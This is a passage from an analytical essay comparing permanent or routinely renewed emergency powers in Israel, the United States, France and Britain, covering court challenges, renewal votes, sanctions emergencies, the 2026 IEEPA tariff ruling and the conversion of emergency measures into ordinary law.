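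The COVID-19 pandemic reversed this decline. In 2020 the government issued emergency regulations almost daily, for purposes such as restricting gatherings and extending financial aid. It also used them to track mobile phones and find people who had been near someone infected. The Supreme Court ruled that the tracking could continue only if the Knesset set up an oversight committee within five days. The pandemic had nothing to do with the armed conflict that had justified the declaration of emergency since 1948, though an epidemic may well justify special powers too. Because the emergency was already in force, the government did not have to ask the Knesset to declare one for the virus.

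### The petition of 1999

In 1999 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) asked the Supreme Court to cancel the emergency declaration, arguing that Israel faced no situation extreme enough to justify it. ACRI said that emergency legislation should give officials limited powers to deal with a specific danger until it passes, but that Israel's had become an open-ended system that weakened the separation of powers and basic rights. ACRI's *Supreme Court Rejects Petition to End Continual State of Emergency* (2012) lists labour rights, property rights and freedom of expression among those affected.

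The state's lawyers replied that the declaration did not violate any rights by itself, and that the Knesset could revoke it at any time. They also agreed with part of the complaint, and said the government was already trying to reduce its dependence on emergency legislation so that the state of emergency could eventually end without leaving gaps in the law. In October 1999 the judges ordered the state to answer the petition and report on its progress. The following year they asked for a work plan with a timetable, but the state sent an update without a detailed plan.

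ACRI had filed its petition during a fairly quiet period, which ended with the second Palestinian uprising in the autumn of 2000. By March 2003 the judges were considering dismissing the case for the time being because of the attacks. ACRI refused to withdraw it and submitted an amended petition with almost the same arguments. The state now warned that cancelling the declaration would create a legal vacuum and leave the authorities without means to fight terrorism.

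The judges kept the case open for years and used it to press for reform. They held twelve hearings and issued more than thirty decisions, and each time the state had to explain what it had done. In 2005 the Knesset replaced an emergency search law from 1969 with an ordinary public-safety statute. It also passed a shipping law that replaced part of the emergency rules on vessels. In June 2009 a government task force began work on detaching legislation from the emergency. Progress was clearest on the orders under the control law. Of 160 in force, the government had cancelled 91 by November 2011, and it expected to cancel dozens more.

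In February 2012 ACRI asked the judges to revoke the declaration but delay the revocation for six months, so that the state could prepare. The delay directly addressed the fear of a legal vacuum. The judges recorded the request in their ruling but did not explain why six months' notice would not be enough.

The judges unanimously dismissed the petition on 8 May 2012. Rubinstein's main reasons were that it had served its purpose by speeding up the reforms and that Israel's security situation did not permit taking necessary emergency powers away from the government. He cited the 2006 war in Lebanon, attacks from Gaza, the Arab Spring, and threats from Iran and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. He added that judges could not assess such dangers better than the government and the security agencies.

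But he also held that there could be "no justification" for using the declaration in matters that required balanced, up-to-date ordinary legislation. He called the pace of reform unsatisfactory and told the state to finish it. Dorit Beinisch, the retired president of the Supreme Court, agreed with the result but described the reform as "too little and too slowly". She and her colleagues had found it practical to treat the declaration separately from its uses, which allowed them to condemn many of the uses without deciding that the emergency itself was unlawful.

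The separation makes sense in principle, since a country can face a grave threat and still misuse its emergency powers, but it worked less well as a remedy. The state had no deadline and no longer had to report to the judges once the case closed. ACRI could petition again if progress stopped, but the first petition had taken thirteen years.

### The laws that still depend on it

The work of detaching laws from the emergency continued after the ruling. In 2016 the Knesset replaced a 1948 ordinance with a counter-terrorism law that the government had already been drafting when the judges dismissed the petition. But politicians paid little attention to the remaining laws. In May 2017 a joint Knesset committee met to hear how ministries were detaching laws from the emergency. The minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 5* (2017), list the chairman, Avi Dichter, as the only member present, and the invited guests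 were three officials from three ministries.

Dozens of laws and orders still rest on the emergency, according to *Basic Law*, a summary by Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority. In June 2019, seven years after the ruling, the Knesset committee's legal team (2019) wrote a review of about twenty pages on the legislation that depended on the emergency. Justice Ministry officials were still preparing updates for the joint committee in June 2022.

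Before the 2021 renewal, *הדיון הקבוע ליום 28.7 בהארכת ההכרזה על מצב חירום* (2021), by experts at the Israel Democracy Institute, advised the joint committee to end the permanent declaration, calling it an anomaly of Israeli constitutional law. It argued that the Knesset kept renewing the declaration because of the laws that depend on it, even though Israel was no longer in the kind of extreme emergency that would justify a permanent declaration. It proposed binding deadlines for the remaining legislation, after which the Knesset would not renew the declaration again.

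Deadlines would address a problem that the earlier promises left unsolved. Ministries have little reason to hurry with new legislation while they can count on another renewal, and the Knesset cannot safely refuse a renewal until the ministries have finished. Each year the government can truthfully tell members that ending the emergency now would disrupt the law, but that does not show that the country is in an emergency.

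### The votes of 2024 and 2026

On 24 December 2024 the Knesset voted 29 to 7 to extend the declared state of emergency for a year. Two members abstained and the other 82 were absent, according to JNS's *Israel’s state of emergency extended for a year*. Fewer than a quarter of the members voted for the extension, even though Israel was in the middle of a long war and few people would have denied that it faced an emergency.

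The vote in November 2026 was even smaller, with members extending the declaration to 18 March 2027 by 8 votes to 1, according to JNS's *Knesset votes to extend longstanding state of emergency*. Parliament normally renews it for a year. The term was shorter this time because of the parliamentary calendar, not a change in the threat. Israel had held an election on 27 October, and the temporary committee that handles such requests until the regular committees are in place could approve only four months. The government will therefore need another vote in the spring.

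Low attendance can mean that members broadly agree, or that they know the result in advance, which is one reason renewal votes become routine. The vote is also a poor test of members' views, because a member who thinks the emergency has gone on too long cannot vote against it without also voting to remove the legal basis of the detention law and the remaining control orders. Section 39 lets existing emergency regulations continue for up to 60 days after an emergency ends, but this grace period does not cover statutes that depend on the emergency.

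The Knesset has extended severe wartime measures with just as few votes. In July 2026 it passed two laws prolonging emergency regulations until 31 January 2027 (NEWSru.co.il, 2026). One, passed by nine votes to none, bars suspects in war-related cases from meeting their lawyers. The other, passed by six votes to none, allows the authorities to hold such suspects for longer. According to the official explanation, new arrests and new evidence still made the measures necessary despite a ceasefire. Emergency regulations are meant to lapse after three months, but these had lasted well beyond that because parliament can extend them by statute.

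### Whether the threat justifies the emergency

Supporters of the declaration can point to a real threat. Israel has fought repeated wars since 1948, and the attack of 7 October 2023 came when many people thought its borders were fairly secure. By the second week of the 2026 war with Iran, some 300 missile attacks had killed at least 15 civilians. Rubinstein described Israel as "a normal country that is not normal" because it is a working democracy whose enemies still threaten its existence. A government that had ended the emergency during a quieter period might have had to restore it soon afterwards.

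Defenders of the emergency powers also argue that governments have used them with restraint. JNS calls their use "measured" and cites an Israel Democracy Institute overview, which found that every emergency order issued in 2024 was related to the war. The courts remained open, elections went ahead, and ministers cancelled more than half of the control orders. JNS overstates the powers when it says that an emergency lets the government ignore court rulings. Section 39 contains no such power and forbids regulations that would prevent people from going to court.

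The government did show restraint in some periods, but that does not explain why the declaration had to cover so much else. A threat from Iran or Hamas cannot justify an apprenticeship law that depends on the declaration, or the use of security powers to build homes for immigrants. The judges accepted this even as they upheld the emergency. Some economic measures are needed in wartime to secure food and fuel and keep ports working. The government could keep a narrow supply law for those cases and deal with ordinary strikes and commercial regulation through ordinary legislation.

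Detaching the security laws from the emergency is more difficult. The 2005 search law no longer depends on the emergency, so ending the emergency would not end the searches. If the Knesset also detached administrative detention, Israel could let the 1948 declaration lapse, but detention without trial would become a permanent part of its ordinary law. Opponents would also lose the yearly vote on it, although a renewal by 8 votes to 1 suggests that the vote is a weak safeguard.

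## National emergencies in the United States

In 1973 a special committee of the US Senate began studying how to end the national emergency that President Harry Truman had declared in December 1950, during the Korean War. The senators found that three other emergencies were still in force. Franklin Roosevelt had declared the oldest in March 1933, when he closed the banks to stop a run on deposits. Richard Nixon had added one over a postal strike in 1970 and another over the balance of payments in 1971. No law required a president to end an emergency, and no president had ended or renewed these four, so the country had been in a declared emergency for forty years.

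The committee counted 470 provisions of federal law that gave the president extra powers during an emergency. He could, among other things, seize property, take control of transport and communications, restrict travel and impose martial law. Presidents had not used most of these powers, but they had become used to relying on old emergency declarations for new purposes. In 1963, for example, the Kennedy administration froze Cuban assets under Truman's Korean War emergency declaration, ten years after the fighting in Korea stopped.

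### How the National Emergencies Act works

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The act first ended most of the powers that rested on the four old declarations, effective September 1978. The two-year delay gave officials time to find an ordinary legal basis for any powers they still needed. ACRI later proposed the same kind of delay for Israel.

For new emergencies, the Act sets out a procedure:

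1. The president declares a national emergency, sends the declaration to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The Act does not define an emergency.
2. The president names the statutes whose powers he intends to use, either in the declaration or in a later order.
3. Every six months, each house of Congress must meet to consider a vote on ending the emergency.
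4. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding 90 days to continue it.
5. The president can end the emergency at any time by proclamation, and Congress can end it by resolution.

The fourth step reversed the old default, under which an emergency continued until somebody ended it. An emergency now ends if the president doesn't renew it, and a few have ended this way. President Barack Obama declared one over swine flu in October 2009 and apparently never renewed or revoked it. But renewing an emergency takes little effort. The president needs no vote or evidence, and the notice can be a few short paragraphs long.

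The six-monthly review proved even weaker, because the Act sets no consequence if Congress skips it. Neither house voted on ending an emergency until 2019, more than forty years after Congress adopted the requirement.

The second step formally restricts the president, since a declaration unlocks no powers until he names them, but he has many to choose from. *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, an essay in Notice & Comment by the Berkeley law professor Elena Chachko, puts the number of emergency provisions in federal law at roughly 150. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that nearly 100 of them have no conditions beyond a declaration.

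### Why Congress can hardly ever end an emergency

The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* made this procedure unworkable. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a former student from Kenya, to stay in the country, and the House of Representatives had overruled them under a law that let either house do so. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing legislation and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. This ruled out "legislative vetoes" of every kind, including the concurrent resolution in the National Emergencies Act.

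In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president who has just declared or renewed an emergency is likely to veto it, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Before *Chadha*, a president needed a majority in at least one house to keep an emergency going, but afterwards 34 of the 100 senators were enough. Chachko points out that Congress removed the legislative vetoes from its emergency statutes without taking back any of the powers it had granted on the understanding that it could veto their use.

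In February 2019 President Donald Trump declared an emergency at the southern border after Congress refused to fund the wall he wanted, and he used it to move money from military construction to the wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Under the original National Emergencies Act, those votes would have ended it, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Both houses tried again that autumn and failed. President Joe Biden ended the emergency on the day he took office in January 2021, and Trump reinstated it on the day he returned in January 2025.

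Congress has ended only one national emergency, which Trump declared over COVID-19 in March 2020. In February 2023 the House voted 229 to 197 to end it, and in March the Senate agreed, 68 to 23. Biden opposed the resolution but signed it on 10 April. He had already announced that the emergency would end on 11 May, so the resolution shortened a three-year emergency by about a month. A veto would probably have held, because the House vote was far below two-thirds. The case shows that Congress can end an emergency when the president no longer cares about keeping it, which is a much smaller power than the one Congress gave itself in 1976.

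### Why most emergencies are sanctions programmes

Before the reforms of the 1970s, presidents took emergency economic measures in peacetime under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War law that Congress had extended in 1933 to cover declared emergencies. In 1977 Congress limited that law to wartime, except for measures already in place, and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to cover other declared emergencies.

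IEEPA applies only when the president has declared a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come at least substantially from abroad. The president may then block property and prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Typically, the Treasury publishes a list of names, banks freeze the accounts of anyone on it, and Americans who continue to do business with those listed can face criminal charges.

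The president can use IEEPA only after declaring a national emergency, and IEEPA sanctions normally end when the emergency does. A president who wants to freeze the assets of Belarusian officials must therefore declare an emergency over Belarus and renew it every year to keep the freeze in place. That emergency has now lasted twenty years. Events in Belarus do not plausibly threaten the life of the American nation, so this emergency would fail the Article 4 test, as would most of the others.

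The Brennan Center's table *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* marks only seven of the 91 declarations made since 1979 as unconnected with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Diamond also treats the border and energy emergencies of January 2025 as outside IEEPA, which would bring the total to nine. Almost all the other declarations concern foreign governments, armed groups, weapons or trade.

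### How many are in force

The Brennan Center table gives the status of each declaration up to late June 2026, when 51 appear to have been in force. The record is clear for 47 of them, but the table shows no renewal for the other four, the early 2025 orders on drug cartels and on imports from Canada, Mexico and China. *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026), a bulletin from the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), shows that Trump renewed these four in a joint notice with the border emergency on 12 January 2026.

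Two more entries, a 2024 order on the sale of Americans' personal data and a January 2025 order on cybersecurity, may not be separate emergencies because both built on earlier ones. The total is therefore between 51 and 53, while Chachko gives 54, up from 30 in 2013. Such counts disagree partly because the government can be vague about whether an order declares a new emergency or expands an existing one. In the January notice, published in the Federal Register (2026), Trump wrote of the Canadian order that he had "declared a national emergency or expanded the scope" of the border emergency.

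Twelve of the 51 had lasted at least twenty years. Of the 38 declarations no longer in force, presidents revoked 32, five seem to have lapsed because nobody renewed them, and Congress ended the one on COVID-19. Several of these endings changed little, because a new declaration replaced the old one. In 2012, for instance, Obama declared a new emergency to protect the proceeds of Russian uranium from seizure and let an older one with the same effect run out a year later.

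Six of the 91 emergencies are titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". Presidents declared them because Congress repeatedly let the ordinary export-control statute expire, and IEEPA allowed the government to keep enforcing the statute's rules. Congress passed a permanent replacement for most of the old statute in 2018, but the sixth of these emergencies, declared in August 2001, was still in force in June 2026.

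On 26 August 2026 Trump declared another emergency under IEEPA, this time over the bulk-power system, the power stations and high-voltage lines that supply the grid (The White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026). He had declared an emergency over the same system in May 2020. Biden suspended that one for 90 days in January 2021, and it then appears to have lapsed. If Trump has renewed every emergency that came due after June, at least 52 are now in force.

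### Four emergencies and the reasons for renewing them

The oldest emergency still in force concerns Iran. President Jimmy Carter declared it and froze the Iranian government's assets in the United States on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, after 444 days, under agreements that also set up a tribunal in The Hague to settle financial claims between the two countries.

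Trump renewed the national emergency over Iran on 3 November 2026 for its forty-eighth year. His notice in the Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), justifies the renewal on the grounds that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still implementing the 1981 agreements. Unlike most governments that renew an emergency, the White House has named events that might end this one. But poor relations are a much weaker ground than a hostage crisis, and they can last for generations. The joint American and Israeli campaign of February 2026 made normal relations even less likely.

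The notice also distinguishes this emergency from a second one over Iran, which dates from 1995 and is renewed separately each March. According to the Brennan Center, the second emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House published the renewal late. The lapse had so little effect that the government continued the same emergency instead of declaring a new one.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush declared two emergencies within ten days. The first gave him military powers, which he used to call reservists to active duty. The second, under IEEPA, froze the assets of people who supported terrorism. Later presidents have kept the first in force and sometimes widened it. In October 2017 Trump added a power to recall retired members of the armed forces, which the Pentagon attributed to a shortage of Air Force pilots. A renewal in August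 2025 took the emergency into its twenty-fifth year. The danger of terrorism remained, but the emergency had also become a way of managing military staffing.

The United States has continuously had a national emergency in force over Iraq since August 1990, when President George H. W. Bush declared one after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Under it, the United States blocked the Iraqi government's property. In May 2003, after American forces had overthrown Saddam Hussein, President George W. Bush declared a new emergency to protect Iraqi property from creditors' lawsuits, chiefly a fund of oil revenue for rebuilding the country. The older emergency ended in 2004. The Brennan Center notes that Obama ended the substantive provisions of the 2003 order in May 2014 but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it again in May 2026.

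Renewing the emergency still has some effect, because an August 2003 order that froze the property of Saddam Hussein's government and its senior officials depends on it. But keeping those assets frozen has little to do with the danger George W. Bush described when he declared the emergency in 2003 to protect money for Iraq's reconstruction.

Biden declared the fourth emergency, over the global trade in illicit drugs, in December 2021. EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026) reports that Trump renewed it in December 2026. The White House said that overdose deaths had fallen by 14 per cent in a year and deaths from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, by 22 per cent. It credited the administration but still called the threat "unusual and extraordinary". RTTNews' *US Names 23 Major Illicit Drug Producing Countries* (2026) reports that the administration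 had already claimed in September that overdose deaths had plunged and that the southern border was sealed and secure. The border emergency also stayed in force after that claim.

A 14 per cent fall in deaths does not end a problem on this scale, but the White House has never named a number that would. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Global Illicit Drug Trade*, the notice for the previous year's renewal, put deaths in the "tens of thousands", and the 2026 notice reportedly used similar wording. That description would still be true if annual deaths fell from 80,000 to 20,000. The White House now presents falling deaths as proof that its measures work, which is also an argument for keeping them, and rising deaths would justify another renewal too.

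This emergency is also one of seven on the June 2026 list that concern drug trafficking or organised crime. In July, Trump renewed another of the seven, over transnational criminal organisations (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Transnational Criminal Organizations*, 2026). Because so many declarations overlap, ending any one of them might leave the government's powers largely unchanged.

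### What the Supreme Court decided about tariffs

No president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff until 2025. That February, Trump declared emergencies largely over illicit drugs and announced tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another emergency over the country's "large and persistent" trade deficits and imposed a tariff of at least 10 per cent on goods from almost every trading partner. Several importers sued, including the educational toy company Learning Resources.

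On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that IEEPA does not allow tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The government relied on a clause that lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that regulating does not ordinarily include taxing, and that the government could not identify a federal statute in which it did. The same clause contains eight other verbs, such as "block", "nullify" and "prohibit", and none of them lets the president raise revenue. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

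The government also argued that a president who may ban imports altogether must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The majority answered that imposing a tariff is a different kind of power because it raises money. This distinction fits the Constitution's division of powers, which gives taxation to Congress. A president who could tax by declaring an emergency would have a source of revenue that Congress had never voted for. The result is still odd, since in an emergency the president may shut out a country's goods entirely but may not charge a 1 per cent duty on them.

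Three of the six judges in the majority, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the "major questions doctrine", under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress for steps of vast economic or political importance. Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough. Brett Kavanaugh, in the main dissent, argued that tariffs had long been an accepted way to regulate foreign commerce. He pointed out that an appeals court had read the same words that way in 1975, in a case about Nixon's import duties, two years before Congress reused them in IEEPA.

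After the ruling, customs officials expected to refund roughly $166 billion, according to Chachko. The judges decided only what IEEPA permits during an emergency, not whether a trade deficit that had lasted for decades could be one. They left intact the power to freeze assets and ban transactions. Presidents can still impose tariffs under other statutes, which have procedures and limits that IEEPA lacks.

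The emergencies remained in effect after the ruling. Trump ended the tariffs the same day, but he also issued a separate order that continued his suspension of duty-free treatment for low-value imports. He had declared the trade-deficit emergency to impose the tariffs, and he renewed it for another year on 24 March 2026, a month after they ended.

American courts seldom question an emergency declaration itself. Diamond writes that they often treat a direct challenge to one as a "political question" that judges should not decide, much as the Egyptian court did in 2008. Judges do examine whether a particular statute allows what the president has done, and Chachko argues that they have become stricter about this under presidents of both parties. They blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA in 2020, and the Supreme Court struck down Biden's plan to cancel student debt, which relied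 on an emergency statute and the COVID-19 emergency. Chachko thinks judges should presume that a broad emergency law adds nothing where Congress has already passed a specific law on the subject.

### Foreign-policy tools and domestic uses

Defenders of the American system usually argue that the word "emergency" makes it sound much worse than it is. Most declarations let the Treasury freeze the assets of foreign officials, arms dealers and militias. They do not allow special courts or detention without trial, and elections and newspapers carry on as usual. The president must publish a notice each year, so the public can at least see what is in force, which Egyptians often could not. Even Diamond, a strong critic of recent practice, calls IEEPA a "standard tool of foreign policy" and thinks most presidents before Trump's second term kept their other emergency powers for real crises.

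Much of this defence is right. A count of 51 emergencies exaggerates how far the United States lives under exceptional rule, and comparing it with Egypt's single emergency would wrongly suggest that the United States is the more extreme case. If Congress gave the president a permanent power to impose sanctions, most of the 51 could end with little noticeable effect. But those who defend the emergencies as a standard tool concede that presidents have made an emergency power routine, and by Greene's argument presidents should have to defend that power on its merits. Presidents avoid this by asserting in an annual notice that the threat continues, and Congress never has to decide whether the sanctions are working.

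The National Emergencies Act also lets a president invoke further powers later under the same declaration, so an emergency declared to impose sanctions may not stay limited to them, as the defence assumes it will. In April 2023 Biden used the drug-trade emergency, which he had declared sixteen months earlier to impose sanctions, as authority to call military reservists to active duty, without needing a new declaration or a vote. Later presidents can do the same with any emergency still in force.

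There is also good evidence that presidents now declare more emergencies over domestic concerns. Chachko finds that before 2010 almost all declarations concerned traditional foreign-policy matters such as terrorism, weapons and rival states. In the fifteen years to 2026, sixteen dealt wholly or partly with domestic concerns, including immigration, supply chains and industrial policy, and thirteen of those came in the last five years. The exact number is debatable because some emergencies, such as Biden's in 2023 over American investment in rivals' technology, are hard to classify as foreign or domestic, but the trend would remain if several were classified differently.

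Diamond instead counts executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency" and do not rely on IEEPA. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued roughly as many of these as any earlier president this century did in four or eight years. At that rate, he would issue about six and a half times as many as in an average term. In his first term, such orders peaked during the pandemic, and his second term has nearly matched that pace without one. The figures come from an environmental law group where Diamond works. Counting a word is a crude method, since an order that mentions an emergency in passing counts as much as one that seizes a factory. The count also misses some important uses of emergency powers, including National Guard deployments and agencies' own emergency measures.

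The clearest domestic case is the energy emergency, which Trump declared on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, on the ground that the country was producing too little energy. Officials have since used it to keep coal plants from closing and to shorten environmental reviews. Over the same period the administration worked to stop wind power. Its hostility to renewable energy contributed to the loss of at least 26.5 gigawatts of planned wind capacity, which Diamond estimates could have supplied almost 10 million homes. A government that feared an electricity shortage would be unlikely to do this. Trump renewed the emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. The war with Iran, which began after the renewal, disrupted energy markets and gives the emergency a better justification now than it had when he declared it.

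Learning Resources won because IEEPA contains words that a judge could interpret, but some of the energy powers give courts much less to interpret. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president direct money into domestic industry subject to various limits. A waiver removes those limits whenever a national emergency is in force, with no other condition. Trump invoked the waiver under the energy emergency, and on 20 April 2026 he issued five more determinations under the Act that expanded that emergency. In 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". The waiver creates that incentive because a president can remove the limits just by declaring an emergency.

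## How France and Britain made exceptional powers ordinary law

On 1 November 2017 France ended a state of emergency that had lasted almost two years. Parliament had just passed a law that put milder versions of four emergency powers into ordinary law. Britain had taken a similar step in 2000, when a permanent anti-terrorism act replaced a series of temporary ones that began in 1974. Both governments presented the change as a return to normal law, while critics thought it made the emergency powers permanent.

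### The French emergency of 2015 to 2017

On the evening of 13 November 2015 gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in Paris, and the government declared a state of emergency from midnight. It used a 1955 law from the Algerian war, as Hennette-Vauchez (2018) notes in *La France sous état d'urgence (14 novembre 2015-1er novembre 2017)*. An emergency under that law lapses after twelve days unless parliament extends it by statute. France also derogated from the European Convention and the UN Covenant.

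The 1955 law gives special powers to the interior minister and the prefects, who represent the central government in each part of the country. They can place people under house arrest, search homes by day or night without a judge's warrant, ban demonstrations and close meeting places. To order house arrest, the minister needs "serious reasons" to think that a person's behaviour threatens security and public order, but the threat does not have to involve terrorism.

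Parliament extended the emergency six times, according to *renforçant la sécurité intérieure et la lutte contre le terrorisme* (Gauvain, 2017), a report for the National Assembly's law committee. The reasons changed. The May 2016 extension was meant to protect a football championship and the Tour de France, and it left out the search power. On 14 July President François Hollande said the emergency would end later that month. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people. Parliament then extended the emergency for six months and restored the search power. The December 2016 extension was partly meant to keep the emergency in force after the 2017 elections, when the government would resign and the 1955 law would otherwise have ended it.

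The authorities carried out more than 4,000 searches, according to interior ministry figures cited in *Visit to France* (Ní Aoláin, 2019), a report by the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, who visited in May 2018. The most detailed account of the results is *Le contrôle parlementaire de l’état d’urgence* (Raimbourg and Poisson, 2016), by two members of parliament, one from the majority and one from the opposition. It found that by 2 December 2016 the searches had led to 670 criminal proceedings, of which 61 concerned terrorism. Only 20 of those 61 were investigations into terrorist conspiracies, and the rest concerned offences such as glorifying terrorism. Successful searches more often turned up drugs, weapons, cash, or breaches of employment and immigration law. The figures for proceedings count cases opened, not convictions.

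The searches became better targeted. Up to late May 2016, 36 of the 605 resulting cases (6 per cent) concerned terrorism. From late July to early December, 25 of 65 did (38 per cent). The Sénat's *Bilan de l'État d'urgence* puts the number of searches in that second period at 590, so only about one in 24 led to a terrorism case. A search can also produce intelligence or disrupt a network without leading to a criminal case. Raimbourg and Poisson took both benefits into account and still called the overall results modest.

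By Gauvain's figures, the interior minister issued 708 house-arrest orders against 439 people. Ní Aoláin writes of more than 700 people, but she seems to be counting orders. Almost half of the orders were issued in the first few months. By June 2017 only 62 people were still under house arrest, about fifteen of them for more than a year.

Some of the measures had little to do with the attacks. The ministry put climate activists under house arrest before the Paris climate conference of December 2015. In July 2016 officials ordered a search of a man they suspected of fraud in selling gold, who had apparently posed online with an assault rifle. Raimbourg and Poisson thought the authorities should deal with such people under ordinary law. They also noticed that officials who had known nothing about the emergency regime in 2015 had since "tamed" it and used it alongside their normal powers, which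 made it harder to end.

### What the law of October 2017 kept

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, had warned that parliament could not renew the emergency indefinitely and thought France should meet a lasting threat with permanent laws. President Emmanuel Macron's government, which took office in May 2017, adopted this argument. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du lundi 25 septembre 2017* (2017), a record of the debate, the government proposed to end the emergency by moving some of its measures into ordinary law.

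The first four articles of the new law draw on the emergency powers, as the think tank Terra Nova (2018) points out. The table compares the main provisions.

| Emergency law of 1955 | Law of 30 October 2017 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prefects set up security zones and control who may stay in them | Prefects set up perimeters around places or events at risk of a terrorist attack | Narrowed: only to prevent terrorism; guards need consent to search people and bags, but may refuse entry |
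| Officials close places of worship and other meeting places, at most until the emergency ends | Prefects close places of worship for up to six months | Narrowed: only to prevent terrorism, with 48 hours' notice to allow a court challenge |
| The minister orders house arrest, with up to twelve hours a day at home and three visits a day to the police | The minister confines a person to an area no smaller than a municipality, with at most one visit a day to the police | Narrowed: only to prevent terrorism; new evidence needed after six months, and a limit of twelve months |
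| Prefects or the minister order searches | A judge authorises searches at a prefect's request | Narrowed: only to prevent terrorism, with a judge's approval beforehand |
| Officials restrict traffic, requisition property and order people to hand in weapons | No direct counterpart | Dropped |

The most important improvement is that a judge now decides whether the police can search a home before they enter it. The minister can still restrict a person's movements without asking a judge, and the person can challenge the order only afterwards. The evidence in those cases often consists of "white notes", which are undated, unsigned intelligence summaries. Ní Aoláin read several and found them too weak a basis for restricting anyone's liberty. She also found that the ministry had moved some people straight from emergency house arrest to the new restrictions, and she considered the combined effect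 excessive.

Amnesty International (2018) criticised the law for allowing restrictions on vague grounds and without full judicial scrutiny. By December 2018 prefects had used it to close seven mosques. UN News' *France* reports that Ní Aoláin accused the country of treating its Muslim minority as a "suspect community". She concluded that the law, combined with France's other counter-terrorism powers, amounted to a "de facto state of qualified emergency in ordinary French law".

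Under the new law's sunset clause, all four measures were due to expire on 31 December 2020. The Senate had wanted the movement restrictions and searches to expire in 2021, but Gauvain's committee brought the date forward. In December 2020 parliament postponed the expiry of all four to 31 July 2021, partly because the pandemic had disrupted its timetable. A law of 30 July 2021 then made them permanent. The government had also wanted to restrict, for up to two years, the movements of some people released from prison after terrorism sentences, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, struck that part down.

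The ministry can now restrict people's movements on a large scale without a state of emergency. It issued more than 500 such orders for the 2024 Paris Olympics, which is more than the number of people it put under house arrest during the whole emergency, although the new restrictions are lighter.

### Britain's temporary acts

On 21 November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The government blamed the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Eight days after the bombings, the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary, told parliament that the act's powers were draconian and, in combination, "unprecedented in peacetime".

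The Act banned the IRA in Great Britain. Police could arrest a terrorist suspect without a warrant and hold him for 48 hours, and the home secretary could extend this by five days. The home secretary could also issue an "exclusion order" to keep a person out of Great Britain without a trial. Many of those excluded were British citizens whom the government sent to Northern Ireland, another part of their own country.

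These powers were to expire after six months unless parliament renewed them. Parliament did so repeatedly and passed replacement acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989, each with "Temporary Provisions" in its title, like the original. The 1984 act extended the detention power to suspects in international terrorism and could last no more than five years. The 1989 act needed yearly renewal but had no such limit.

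In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Brogan v. the United Kingdom* that the police had broken the Convention by holding four men for more than four days without bringing them before a judge. Britain kept its power to detain suspects for up to seven days and derogated from the right to liberty. The Court accepted that derogation in 1993.

The Terrorism Act 2000 made most of the system permanent and applied it throughout the United Kingdom. Lord Lloyd, a senior judge, had recommended a permanent law in 1996, arguing that Britain would face terrorism even after peace in Northern Ireland. The Act's timing fits poorly with the norm-and-exception model, because the powers became permanent two years after the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 had largely ended the conflict that justified the temporary acts.

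The new act brought one clear legal gain by having judges, not the home secretary, decide whether the police could hold a suspect for more than 48 hours. This allowed Britain to withdraw its derogation in February 2001. Exclusion orders had already ended because parliament did not renew that power in 1998.

The act expanded other powers. It defined terrorism to include serious damage to property and violence for religious or ideological causes, at home or abroad. It also let senior officers authorise searches of people in a given area without suspicion, for up to 28 days at a time. The Metropolitan Police continuously renewed its authorisation for the whole of London for years. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the power in 2010, and parliament later replaced it with a narrower one.

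The maximum time in police detention rose from seven days to 14 in 2004 and to 28 in 2006. Parliament required the 28-day limit to be renewed every year, and in January 2011 a new government let it lapse. The limit returned to 14 days, still twice what the home secretary could order in 1974.

### The Patriot Act's sunset clauses

In March 2006, the US Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary provisions permanent but kept end dates for two of them. One allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other allowed secret orders for business records. The National Security Agency used the business-records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk.

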